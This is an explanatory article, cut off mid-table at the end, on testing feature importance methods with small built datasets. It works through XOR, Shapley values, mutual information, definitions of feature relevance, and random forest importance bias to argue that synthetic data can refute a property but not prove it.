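# Testing feature importance methods on synthetic datasets: why built data can refute a property but not prove it

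## What is a feature importance method, and what does it mean to test one on built data?

A feature importance method gives each input variable of a dataset, or of a model trained on it, a number for how much the variable matters. In a model that predicts diabetes, blood pressure might score higher than age. In an image classifier, the pixels that led to a label might score highest. Analysts use these scores to find variables they can drop and variables worth studying further, and to check what a model relies on. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) lists 468 methods, counting variants. The methods often give different answers, and on ordinary data nobody can look up which one is right. So researchers also build artificial datasets from a known rule. At least part of the right answer then follows from the rule, and they can check whether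 a method produces it.

### A dataset with four rows

One very small dataset is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows occur equally often. The input columns X₁ and X₂ are the features, and Y, the column to predict, is the target. Because Y takes one of a few fixed values, predicting it is a classification task, and each value of Y is a class label. Y equals 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. Logicians call this operation "exclusive or" (XOR), and the table is the XOR dataset.

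In the two rows where X₁ is 0, Y is 0 once and 1 once, and the same is true where X₁ is 1. Knowing only X₁ therefore leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does knowing only X₂. But X₁ and X₂ together determine Y.

A classifier is a function that takes a row's feature values and returns a class, usually by computing a score or probability for each class. A classifier that has learned the XOR rule classifies all four rows correctly. A feature importance method applied to this dataset, or to this classifier, returns one number for X₁ and one for X₂.

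A local feature importance score explains one prediction, while a global score covers a whole dataset or model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a local score as a share of the credit or blame for that prediction. Many global scores are averages of local ones, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, often with the signs removed first so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel.

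Methods also differ in what they need as input. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) separates scores that depend only on the data from scores that depend on a fitted model. Computing the correlation between X₁ and Y, for example, needs only the data. Other methods examine how a trained classifier responds to its inputs, so a feature that the classifier ignores gets no credit, however informative it may be. Pries and colleagues call a method "model-agnostic" if it uses no prediction model, while most authors use the term for methods that work with any model. Researchers disagree about whether importance should describe the data or the model.

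### Four families of methods

The simplest methods measure the association between one feature and the target. Correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the target, whatever the shape of the relation. On the XOR dataset, every such measure is zero for both features, because knowing either feature alone doesn't help predict the target.

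Permutation importance starts from a trained model. The analyst shuffles the values in one column, which breaks the link between that feature and everything else, and records how much worse the model predicts. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big],$$

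where L is a measure of prediction error, f̂ is the model, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature and X₋ⱼ stands for all the others. Take a perfect XOR classifier and let L be the share of wrong labels. Before shuffling the error is 0. After the analyst shuffles X₁, that column amounts to a coin toss and the classifier is right half the time, so X₁ scores 0.5. X₂ scores the same. The choice of L matters a good deal: Ewald and colleagues work through this example with cross-entropy, an error measure that punishes confident mistakes without limit, and the importance comes out infinite.

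A third family of methods derives importance from the model's slopes or weights. In a linear model, the coefficients can serve directly as importance scores. LIME, a popular local method, varies one input many times, fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs and reports that linear model's coefficients. Methods for neural networks usually use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark study on tabular data, includes two standard gradient methods. Input times gradient multiplies the feature's value by the slope at that point. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by the change in the feature's value.

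Input times gradient and integrated gradients can disagree even on XOR. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR on all four inputs, and its slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. When both features are 1, input times gradient gives each feature a score of −1. Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the reference, gives each a score of 0, because the slope falls linearly from 1 to −1 along the path and so averages 0.

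The fourth family rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the features are the players. Suppose the features join the dataset one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds on arrival. What a feature adds depends on which others are already there, so the rule averages over every possible order of arrival. In symbols, with n features in a set N and v(S) for the value of a set S of features, the score of feature i is

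$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The term in brackets is what i then adds.

The formula leaves v open, and somebody has to choose it. Pries and colleagues let v(S) be how fully the features in S determine the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure compares the distribution of Y before and after one learns the features in S, and divides the average shift by the largest shift possible. For XOR:

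- The empty set has value 0.
- X₁ alone has value 0, because Y stays at fifty-fifty, and the same goes for X₂ alone.
- X₁ and X₂ together have value 1, because they fix Y.

There are two orders of arrival. If X₁ comes first it adds 0, and X₂ then adds 1. If X₂ comes first, X₁ adds the 1. Averaged over both orders,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and X₂ also gets one half. The scores sum to 1, the value of the full set, as Shapley scores always do when the empty set is worth nothing.

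Different choices of the value function v give different methods. SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, is local and defines v(S) as the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, a global method based on predictive power.

Fryer and colleagues ran several methods on 10,000 rows of XOR data. For the scores that need a model, they trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The trained model classified a validation set perfectly.

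| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature dependence (four measures) | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, with distance correlation as v | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The scores differ partly because the methods use different units. Distance correlation, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations, is 0.53 for the pair, and each feature gets half of that, while SHAP scores are in the units of the model's output. But changing the units can't make scores of 1 and 0 equal. XGBoost's built-in method produces such uneven scores on XOR because it credits each feature with the gain in accuracy at the branches that use it, and nearly all of that gain goes to one of the two features.

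### Why real data has no answer key

The rule behind XOR is known, so a reader can at least argue about what the scores should be. With real data, nobody has the true formula that links income, age and past debts to a loan default, and nobody knows in advance which of those columns a trained network depends on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with photographs of birds. If a species nearly always appears against the same kind of background, the classifier may be using the background, so the outline of the bird is not necessarily the correct answer. Removing a feature and watching the prediction does not settle the matter either. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that on natural data something has to replace the removed feature, and the replacement may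 produce an input unlike any the model has encountered.

Feature importance methods can disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with local methods, and 21 said they had often seen such disagreement. The researchers also applied six methods to models trained on four real datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and labels each defendant as high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for multiple defendants.

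Global methods can also disagree. Ewald and colleagues trained one model on 731 days of bike-rental records and scored its features by permutation importance and by a method that retrains the model without each feature in turn. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began in the top six, but in different orders. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) report that high blood pressure ranked first of twelve features by SHAP and last by permutation importance. They suspect that the model could still use related columns, such as high cholesterol, once blood pressure was shuffled. The correlations between methods across all twelve features were not statistically significant, so this case is little more than an illustration.

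Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace much of it to methods that compute different quantities under the same name. But users still have little basis for choosing between the methods. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses indicated that people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

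### Properties, and the steps of a test

Even when we don't know the correct importances for a real dataset, we can say how a sound method should behave. A property is a general statement about how a method behaves on every dataset or model of some class. Mathematically minded authors often call the properties they want "axioms". Three examples from the list by Pries and colleagues follow.

A clone is an exact copy of a column, so it carries the same information as the original and should get the same score. If Y equals X and the dataset also contains a clone of X, the Shapley calculation above gives X and its clone one half each.

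A feature importance method should assign zero to null-independent features. A feature is null-independent if it adds no information about the target, either alone or together with any set of other features. For example, a column that holds the same value in every row is null-independent. X₁ in the XOR dataset is independent of Y on its own, but it is not null-independent because it adds a great deal of information when X₂ is also known.

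The order of the columns should not affect their scores. If someone swaps two columns, each score should move with its column. A method that breaks ties in favour of whichever column comes first would violate this property.

Testing such a property on a built dataset, meaning a synthetic one made by a known rule, takes four steps. To test the claim that null-independent features get zero importance, for example, the tester first adds a third binary column, X₃, to the XOR dataset and includes each of the eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and X₃ exactly 125 times. Pries and colleagues fix these counts instead of drawing rows at random. When they drew 1,000 rows at random as an example, each combination occurred between 109 and 136 times, and counts that uneven could leave X₃ with a little accidental information about Y.

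The tester next derives what must hold. X₃ adds nothing to any set of features, so its score must be zero. The tester does not need to know the right scores for X₁ and X₂. A test's ground truth is whatever the tester treats as correct, which can be a full list of scores or a single fact about them. Fryer and colleagues checked only whether the two XOR features had equal scores, so SHAP's 3.19 and 3.19 pass. Pries and colleagues require each score to be one half, so the same scores fail.

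The tester then trains a classifier if the method needs one, runs the method, and compares its output with the ground truth. Computed scores are rarely exact, so the comparison needs a tolerance, the largest distance from the expected value that still counts as a pass. Pries and colleagues set theirs at 0.01, so if the correct score is zero, a method passes with a score of 0.01 or −0.01 but fails with 0.05.

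## Why can one dataset refute a property when many cannot prove it?

The statement that null-independent features get zero importance covers every dataset containing such a feature, and one could build infinitely many of them. If a method gives a null-independent feature a score of 0.3 on just one dataset, the statement is false for that method, however well it does elsewhere. Correct zeros on a thousand datasets would not prove the statement, because the method may still give a wrong score on the next one.

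In symbols, a property of this kind has the form

$$\text{for every dataset } D \text{ in the class } C:\; P(D),$$

where P(D) means that the method behaves as required on D. If the property is true, P holds for any particular dataset in the class. So if P fails for one of them, the property is false. Logicians call this step modus tollens. There is no matching step in the other direction, because P(D₁), P(D₂) and so on up to P(Dₙ) do not logically imply anything about the dataset after that.

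In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no set of observations can verify a law of nature, because the law covers an unlimited number of cases, but that a single observation can contradict it. He therefore proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. Pries and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their tests of feature importance methods, and write that their datasets can serve only as counterexamples. Unlike a law of nature, though, a property of a feature importance method is often a mathematical statement, which a proof can sometimes establish.

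### Eleven datasets with the right scores

The asymmetry is easy to check by hand in one family of datasets from their study. Each row has a hidden switch, which is 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise. The target depends only on feature 1 when the switch is 1, and only on feature 2 when the switch is 2.

A separate fair coin toss sets each feature in a row to 0 or 2. If the switch is 2, both features then increase by 1. The target is half the value of the chosen feature, rounded down, so feature values of 0 and 1 give a target of 0, and values of 2 and 3 give a target of 1.

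| Switch (hidden) | X₁ | X₂ | Y | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | p/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | p/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | p/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1−p)/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | (1−p)/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | (1−p)/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | (1−p)/4 |

The dataset has no column for the switch, but either feature reveals it, because even values occur only with switch 1 and odd values only with switch 2. With probability p, X₁ alone is therefore enough to determine Y. Otherwise X₁ is odd, Y depends on X₂, and knowing X₁ doesn't help predict Y. Pries and colleagues conclude that the natural scores are p for X₁ and 1−p for X₂, though they grant that what counts as the correct score is subjective. They built eleven of these datasets, with p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

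Now take mutual information as the importance score, measured in bits: a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. With H(Y) for the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X₁) for the average uncertainty that remains once X₁ is known,

$$I(X_1;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_1).$$

Y is 1 in half of the rows, whatever p is, so H(Y) = 1. Once X₁ is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0 with probability p and 1 bit with probability 1−p. That gives

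$$I(X_1;Y) = 1 - \big(p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot 1\big) = p.$$

The same calculation for X₂, with the roles of the two features swapped, gives 1−p.

With p = 0.3 and 1,000 rows, for example, the dataset contains 75 copies of each of the first four rows in the table and 175 copies of each of the last four. Mutual information gives X₁ exactly 0.3 and X₂ exactly 0.7. It matches the wanted scores on all eleven datasets, so the test needs no tolerance. The calculation holds for any p, so a tester could also try p = 0.15, p = 0.37 and so on forever without finding a failure.

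### The twelfth dataset

On XOR, neither feature alone reduces the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, so mutual information gives both a score of 0. This twelfth dataset refutes the claim that mutual information values features correctly, which the eleven successes had not proved.

Pries and colleagues want X₁ and X₂ to score one half each on XOR, but the refutation doesn't depend on that exact figure. Together, the two features remove the one bit of uncertainty about Y, so a method that is supposed to credit features for the information they provide cannot score both zero.

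The eleven datasets could not expose this flaw because they all have the same structure. In each of them, the information that the features carry separately adds up to the information they carry together: p + (1−p) = 1. When that happens with two features, the Shapley value of a feature equals its value alone. For X₁ it is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-p)\big) = p.$$

So a method that scores each feature alone and a method that divides up the joint information give identical scores for every p. On XOR, the information is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for both together, so the two methods give different scores.

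Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar ambiguity inside a neural network. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that text can show which. Telling the two apart requires an input from outside the training data, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

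The hand calculation matches what Pries and colleagues found when they ran the methods. Their implementation of mutual information passed all eleven probability datasets but returned only zeros on XOR. So did the Fechner correlation and a consistency measure from rough set theory. A method listed as RF passed the eleven datasets and also correctly gave the two XOR features one half each. But it failed on datasets whose features hold no information about the target, where the scores should sum to zero.

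A defender of mutual information can respond to XOR in two ways. They can narrow the class of datasets, for instance to those in which the features' separate contributions add up to their joint contribution. Or they can redefine importance as what a feature reveals on its own, which makes zero the correct score for both XOR features. Popper admitted that one can always escape a refutation in these ways, by adding an assumption or changing a definition, but he argued that the scientific method should exclude such escapes.

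Both responses can be reasonable, as long as the defender admits that the property has changed. The narrowed property is also weaker, because it no longer rules out anything on datasets like XOR, and Popper observed that a law conveys more information the more observations it rules out. This matters in practice because an analyst with real data usually doesn't know beforehand whether the features interact in that way.

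### When testing every case is possible

Tests can prove a property if the class of datasets is finite and small. One such class contains the datasets with two binary features in which all four combinations of values occur equally often and each combination has a fixed target of 0 or 1. There are only 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in the target column, so a tester can score all 16.

Two of the 16 datasets have a constant target, so there is nothing to predict. Mutual information gives at least one feature a positive score on 12 of the other 14. It gives both features zero only on XOR and on its mirror image, in which the target is 1 when the features are equal. Because this check covers every dataset in the class, it proves a small property, which is that within the class mutual information misses all the available information only on those two datasets.

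But the class grows very quickly with the number of features. With three binary features there are 256 ways to fill in the target column, with five there are more than 4 billion, and with ten the number has 309 digits. The class becomes infinite if we also allow features with more values, unequal frequencies or some randomness in the target.

Computer scientists faced the same problem when testing programs and circuits. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and although each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, testing every input would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that it has none.

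Dijkstra also explained why people want such a general guarantee. Over its lifetime, the circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so users need all of them to be right. Similarly, an analyst will apply a feature importance method to only a handful of datasets, but whoever tests the method beforehand cannot know which ones.

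The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's sentence is too strong, because tests can rule out bugs if they cover every input or are combined with proof. The second approach is to divide the inputs into groups, prove that a correct result for one member of a group guarantees correct results for the rest, and then test one member of each group. Mutual information allows a simple version of this because it depends only on how often each combination of values occurs, not on what the values are called. One calculation on XOR therefore also covers the same table with 0 and 1 replaced by 1 and 2, or by red and blue.

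Such groupings are rarely available for the datasets people care about. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that benchmarks with a known ground truth provide only partial validation, because they cannot cover every realistic configuration. They still consider such benchmarks very useful for finding failures and ruling out methods through counterexamples, and they recommend theoretical analysis alongside them wherever possible.

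### Claims that one dataset can prove

Some statements about feature importance methods are only about what can happen, such as "adding a feature can raise another feature's score." Such a statement is true if the effect occurs on at least one dataset, so the asymmetry is reversed. One such dataset proves the statement, but no finite number of failed attempts to find one refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* article gives "unicorns exist" as an example of this kind of claim. Failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

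Pries and colleagues prove two existence claims about their own method with one small example each. In the XOR dataset without X₂, X₁ scores 0, and adding X₂ raises its score to one half. In a dataset whose only feature X equals the target, X scores 1, and adding a clone lowers X's score to one half.

They then checked whether the other methods in their collection could also produce a rise and a fall. For each method, they compared scores before and after adding a column, on several pairs of datasets, and looked for a change of more than 0.01. In the study's other sixteen tests, a method fails when the researchers find a counterexample. These two tests concern existence claims, which no single dataset can contradict, so the researchers reversed the rule and counted a method as failed if they found no example.

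| Claim | Case found (pass) | No case found (fail) | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature can raise a score | 243 | 216 | 9 |
| Adding a feature can lower a score | 314 | 145 | 9 |

Pries and colleagues acknowledge that a method that failed may still be capable of such a change on other datasets. A method can fail for several reasons. Its scores may never respond to other columns. For example, the mutual information formula for X₁ contains only X₁ and Y, so adding columns cannot change the score. The verdict is then correct, but only the formula proves it. Alternatively, the method may respond on datasets that the study did not include, or it may have responded by less than 0.01, which is quite possible if all its scores are very small.

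The researchers did, however, choose datasets on which their own method produces a rise and a fall. A fail therefore shows that the method under test gave no such response on those datasets, though it might on others. The study then adds up each method's passes and fails over all eighteen tests, which is a problem because a fail doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In sixteen tests it means that a property is false. In these two it means only that nobody has yet found an example, so "not found" would have been a more accurate label.

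Passes also call for caution, because one dataset proves an existence claim only if the observed change is real, and some methods give different scores on each run. Pries and colleagues ran one random-forest method twice on the same five-feature dataset. With nothing added between runs, one score rose from 11.7 to 12.0 and another from 15.2 to 15.6. These rises are 30 and 40 times the threshold of 0.01. The researchers did not average such methods over repeated runs, so some of the 243 methods credited with a rise may have passed by chance. For a method with random output, a claim about average scores over many runs makes more sense.

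### Claims that mix "for every" and "there is"

Many useful claims combine both forms, and what a single dataset can show depends on how they are combined. One example is the claim that whenever the features together determine a varying target, at least one feature scores above zero. It has the form "for every dataset, there is a feature". Because a dataset has a finite number of columns, a tester can check them all, so one dataset is enough to refute the claim. XOR refutes it for mutual information, which gives every feature in that dataset a score of zero.

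A property is harder to refute when its "there is" part covers endless possibilities. Consider the claim that for every feature in every dataset, there is some column whose addition would raise the feature's score. A tester who tries a million columns without success has not refuted it. For the method of Pries and colleagues, one dataset refutes the claim when combined with a proof about all possible added columns. In that dataset, the target equals X, X is the only feature, and X scores 1. Pries and colleagues prove that no score of their method can exceed 1, so no added column can raise X's score.

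Other claims begin with "there is", such as "there is an upper limit that no score exceeds". A score of 4.2 refutes "every score lies between 0 and 1", but it doesn't refute this claim, because the limit could be 5. Refuting it requires a way to build a dataset that scores above whatever limit is proposed, which is possible for mutual information. If a feature is a copy of a target with k equally likely classes, its score is log₂ k bits, which is 1 for two classes, 3 for eight and 10 for 1,024. With enough classes, the score exceeds any proposed limit.

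The same reasoning shows that no fixed number of rows is large enough for every dataset. Pries and colleagues describe a dataset with five features and a target, each drawn independently from ten values. The features are unrelated to the target, so all scores should be zero. But the features have 100,000 possible combinations of values. In a sample with far fewer rows than that, hardly any combination occurs twice, so the features appear to determine the target completely, and Pries and colleagues' method gives each feature a score of about one fifth. More rows would fix the scores for this dataset, but ten such features have 10 billion combinations, and adding features can make any fixed number of rows too small.

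A single dataset can even show that two properties are incompatible. Haufe and colleagues argue that, for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Pries and colleagues want a score of zero only for null-independent features. For X₁ in the XOR dataset, the first property requires a score of zero and the second requires a nonzero score, so no method, existing or future, can have both.

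### Making a claim precise enough to refute

A dataset can refute a claim only if the claim is specific enough to be contradicted, and claims about interpretability methods are often too vague for that. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field has relied too heavily on intuition and appealing pictures, and they ask researchers to state hypotheses that could be proved false. They show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step, using the example of neurons that respond mainly to one pattern in an image, such as curves.

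Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could contradict this claim, because nobody has said what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation. The next version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons. This is testable, but Leavitt and Morcos consider it weak, since finding that something exists usually reveals little about whether it matters. A better version predicts that switching these neurons off will make the network less accurate. The strongest version predicts that the loss of accuracy will grow with the neuron's selectivity and will affect images that contain the pattern. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network stores the pattern across many neurons, and a result that would favour that explanation.

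The same steps work for a feature importance method. The claim "mutual information captures what matters" is too vague to test. The eleven probability datasets prove that "there are datasets on which mutual information gives the right scores", but this gives an analyst no reason to trust the score on a twelfth. One dataset can refute the claim that "on every dataset, a feature with zero mutual information is useless for predicting the target", and XOR does. A tester can also name an alternative method in advance, such as the Shapley value, and pick a dataset on which the two methods give different scores.

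Lee and colleagues make falsifiability one of three standards for interpretability claims. The other two are that the findings hold up when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the inputs, and that they correctly predict how a model will behave in new situations. They call falsifiability necessary but not sufficient, and the probability datasets show why. The claim that mutual information gives the right scores on every dataset was false, even though it was falsifiable and passed all eleven tests.

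## Which beliefs about importance did small built datasets overturn first?

Researchers used built datasets to refute ideas about importance decades before Pries and colleagues collected their 468 methods. One early example, with only eight rows, concerns which features are relevant to the target at all, a question that comes before any scoring.

### Eight rows and four definitions of relevance

In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) wanted to select the features worth giving to a learning program, so they needed a definition of a relevant feature. They set out four definitions from the literature, partly in their own formal wording, and tested each on a dataset they called correlated XOR.

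| X₁ | X₂ | X₄ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each line of the table stands for two rows of the dataset, one with X₃ = 0 and X₅ = 1 and the other with X₃ = 1 and X₅ = 0. All eight rows are equally likely. The target Y is the XOR of X₁ and X₂, X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. Predicting Y requires X₁ and only one of X₂ and X₄. X₃ and X₅ don't help.

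In the table below, Sᵢ stands for all the features except Xᵢ, and lowercase letters stand for particular values. A feature counts as relevant if the condition holds for at least one choice of values.

| Definition | Xᵢ is relevant if | Relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it appears in every logical formula for the target | X₁ |
| 2 | p(y given xᵢ) ≠ p(y) | none |
| 3 | p(y and sᵢ, given xᵢ) ≠ p(y and sᵢ) | all five |
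| 4 | p(y given xᵢ and sᵢ) ≠ p(y given sᵢ) | X₁ |

Definition 1 fails because two formulas describe the target equally well. Y is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, or equivalently when X₁ and X₄ are equal. Neither X₂ nor X₄ appears in both formulas, so both are irrelevant under the definition.

Definition 2 applies to one feature at a time, and in this dataset no single feature changes the odds of Y. It would also exclude suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target but help remove noise from another feature.

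Definition 3 takes the other columns into account, but it counts too many features as relevant. Once we know that X₃ is 1, four of the eight rows become impossible, so their probability drops from 1/8 to zero, which makes X₃ relevant. But X₃ would also be relevant if Y were a coin toss, because knowing X₃ reveals X₅. Under this definition, any feature that depends on another feature is relevant, whatever the target is.

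Under definition 4, a feature is relevant only if it adds information once all the others are known. X₂ and X₄ each add nothing when the other is present, so both count as irrelevant. An analyst who followed definition 1 or 4 and discarded every feature that counted as irrelevant would keep only X₁, and would then predict Y no better than a coin toss.

The eight rows refute the claim that these definitions separate the features one needs from those one can discard. They don't refute the definitions themselves, since a definition cannot be false in the way that a claim about a method can. The problem is also more common than one might expect from an artificial dataset. Analysts often encode a colour with four possible values as four columns, one per colour, with a 1 in the column that applies. Any three columns determine the fourth, so all four would be irrelevant under most of the definitions,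 as John and colleagues point out.

They replaced the single notion with two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it meets definition 4, meaning that dropping it loses information even when all the other features remain. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to at least one smaller set of features. In correlated XOR, X₁ is strongly relevant. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, because adding either one to X₁ alone determines Y. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant, because they add no information to any set.

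Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, also put the two degrees in terms of the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows all the true probabilities and always picks the likeliest class. In that wording, a feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the ideal classifier perform worse. The two wordings are not quite equivalent, as another small dataset shows. Take 40 rows with ten for each combination of two binary features:

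| X₁ | X₂ | Rows with Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 |

If X₁ is 1, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8, and learning X₂ changes it to 0.7 or 0.9, so X₂ meets definition 4. But the best guess is always that Y equals X₁, so knowing X₂ doesn't raise accuracy above 80%.

The method of Pries and colleagues also gives X₂ a score of zero here, because X₂ does not increase the average shift in the probabilities for Y. Knowing X₁ moves the probability that Y is 1 by 0.3. Knowing both features moves it by 0.2 in half of the rows and by 0.4 in the other half, which also averages 0.3. So a feature can be null-independent by their formula and still change the probability that Y is 1.

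An analyst also cannot choose features for a particular learning program by relevance alone. Kohavi and John consider a target that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ are both 1 or when X₃ is 1. All three features are relevant, but if the classifier can only join conditions with "and", its best rule uses X₃ alone and is right in seven of the eight equally likely cases. Conversely, a column that always holds 1 is irrelevant by every definition, but a linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it, because the column's weight can serve as an adjustable threshold.

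### Noise that scores higher when it has more categories

A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a resampled version of the data, and combines their predictions. Genetics researchers began using random forest importance scores to shortlist genes and other variables. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) asked whether the scores depend on anything besides how informative a variable is.

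They simulated datasets of 120 rows with five features. X₁ was continuous, and X₂ to X₅ had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The target was a fair coin toss, drawn independently of all five, so no feature deserved a higher score than any other. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and recorded three scores:

- how often the trees chose a feature for a split;
- Gini importance, which adds up how much purer the classes become at a feature's splits;
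- permutation importance.

The standard R implementation, randomForest, chose features with many categories more often. Gini importance favoured them even more strongly, along with the continuous feature. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for every feature, but the scores of the 20-category feature varied the most from run to run, so in any one analysis its score could be far above or below the others.

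The simulation refuted freedom from bias, a claim about averages over many datasets. A single high score for X₅ would not have refuted it, because chance can make a noise feature look informative in one sample, so the test needed repeated runs. Permutation importance is unbiased if that means noise features get zero on average, but not if it means they are equally likely to rank first.

Strobl and colleagues trace the preference to two causes. One is that a tree tries the possible ways to split the rows on each feature and keeps the best one. A feature with k categories allows 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 splits into two groups, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for 20. With so many attempts, some split will probably look good by accident. Suppose a pure noise feature has 20 categories, each holding six rows with random labels. Grouping the categories by their majority label then classifies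 about 66% of the rows correctly on average. For a noise feature with two categories of 60 rows each, the figure is about 55%.

The other cause is the resampling. Each tree normally gets a bootstrap sample of 120 rows drawn with replacement, so some rows appear two or three times and others not at all. The duplicates exaggerate any accidental link between a feature and the target, especially when each category holds only a few rows. Strobl and colleagues found that a standard test of independence worked correctly on the original samples but indicated links that did not exist on bootstrap samples. Collecting more rows doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the data.

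Both causes also explain the erratic permutation scores. Trees use features with many categories more often and closer to the top, so shuffling such a feature changes more predictions, which can raise or lower accuracy.

The remedy is to use a different implementation, cforest, and to draw its samples without replacement. cforest chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that takes the number of categories into account, but it still showed some bias with bootstrap samples. In a further simulation, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category feature X₂ informative and counted how often it had the highest permutation importance of the five features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

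| Chance of Y = 1 in the two categories of X₂ | randomForest, bootstrap | cforest, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

The bias also affected predictions. In the strongest of these settings, randomForest misclassified 40% of new rows and cforest 34%, while a rule that used only X₂ would misclassify 30%.

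In a sample of 120 rows, a 20-category feature does carry more accidental information about the labels than a feature with fewer categories, so its higher Gini importance accurately describes the sample. But researchers who shortlist genes want to know which variables will still predict the disease in other patients, and accidental information won't.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) later reported, in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, that the forest scores also favour features that correlate with each other, and they proposed a different way of shuffling. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, corrected Gini importance for the number of categories a feature has, with almost no loss of speed.

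### A symptom that matters more and scores less

Gain, a measure closely related to Gini importance, credits a feature with the total drop in prediction error at its splits. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested gain for a property they call consistency. A measure is consistent if a feature's score never goes down when the model is changed to give that feature a larger effect on the output. Consistency concerns a change from one model to another, so a counterexample must include both models.

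Their two small trees predict a risk score from two symptoms. Each combination of symptoms is equally common, and the trees predict the data perfectly.

| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
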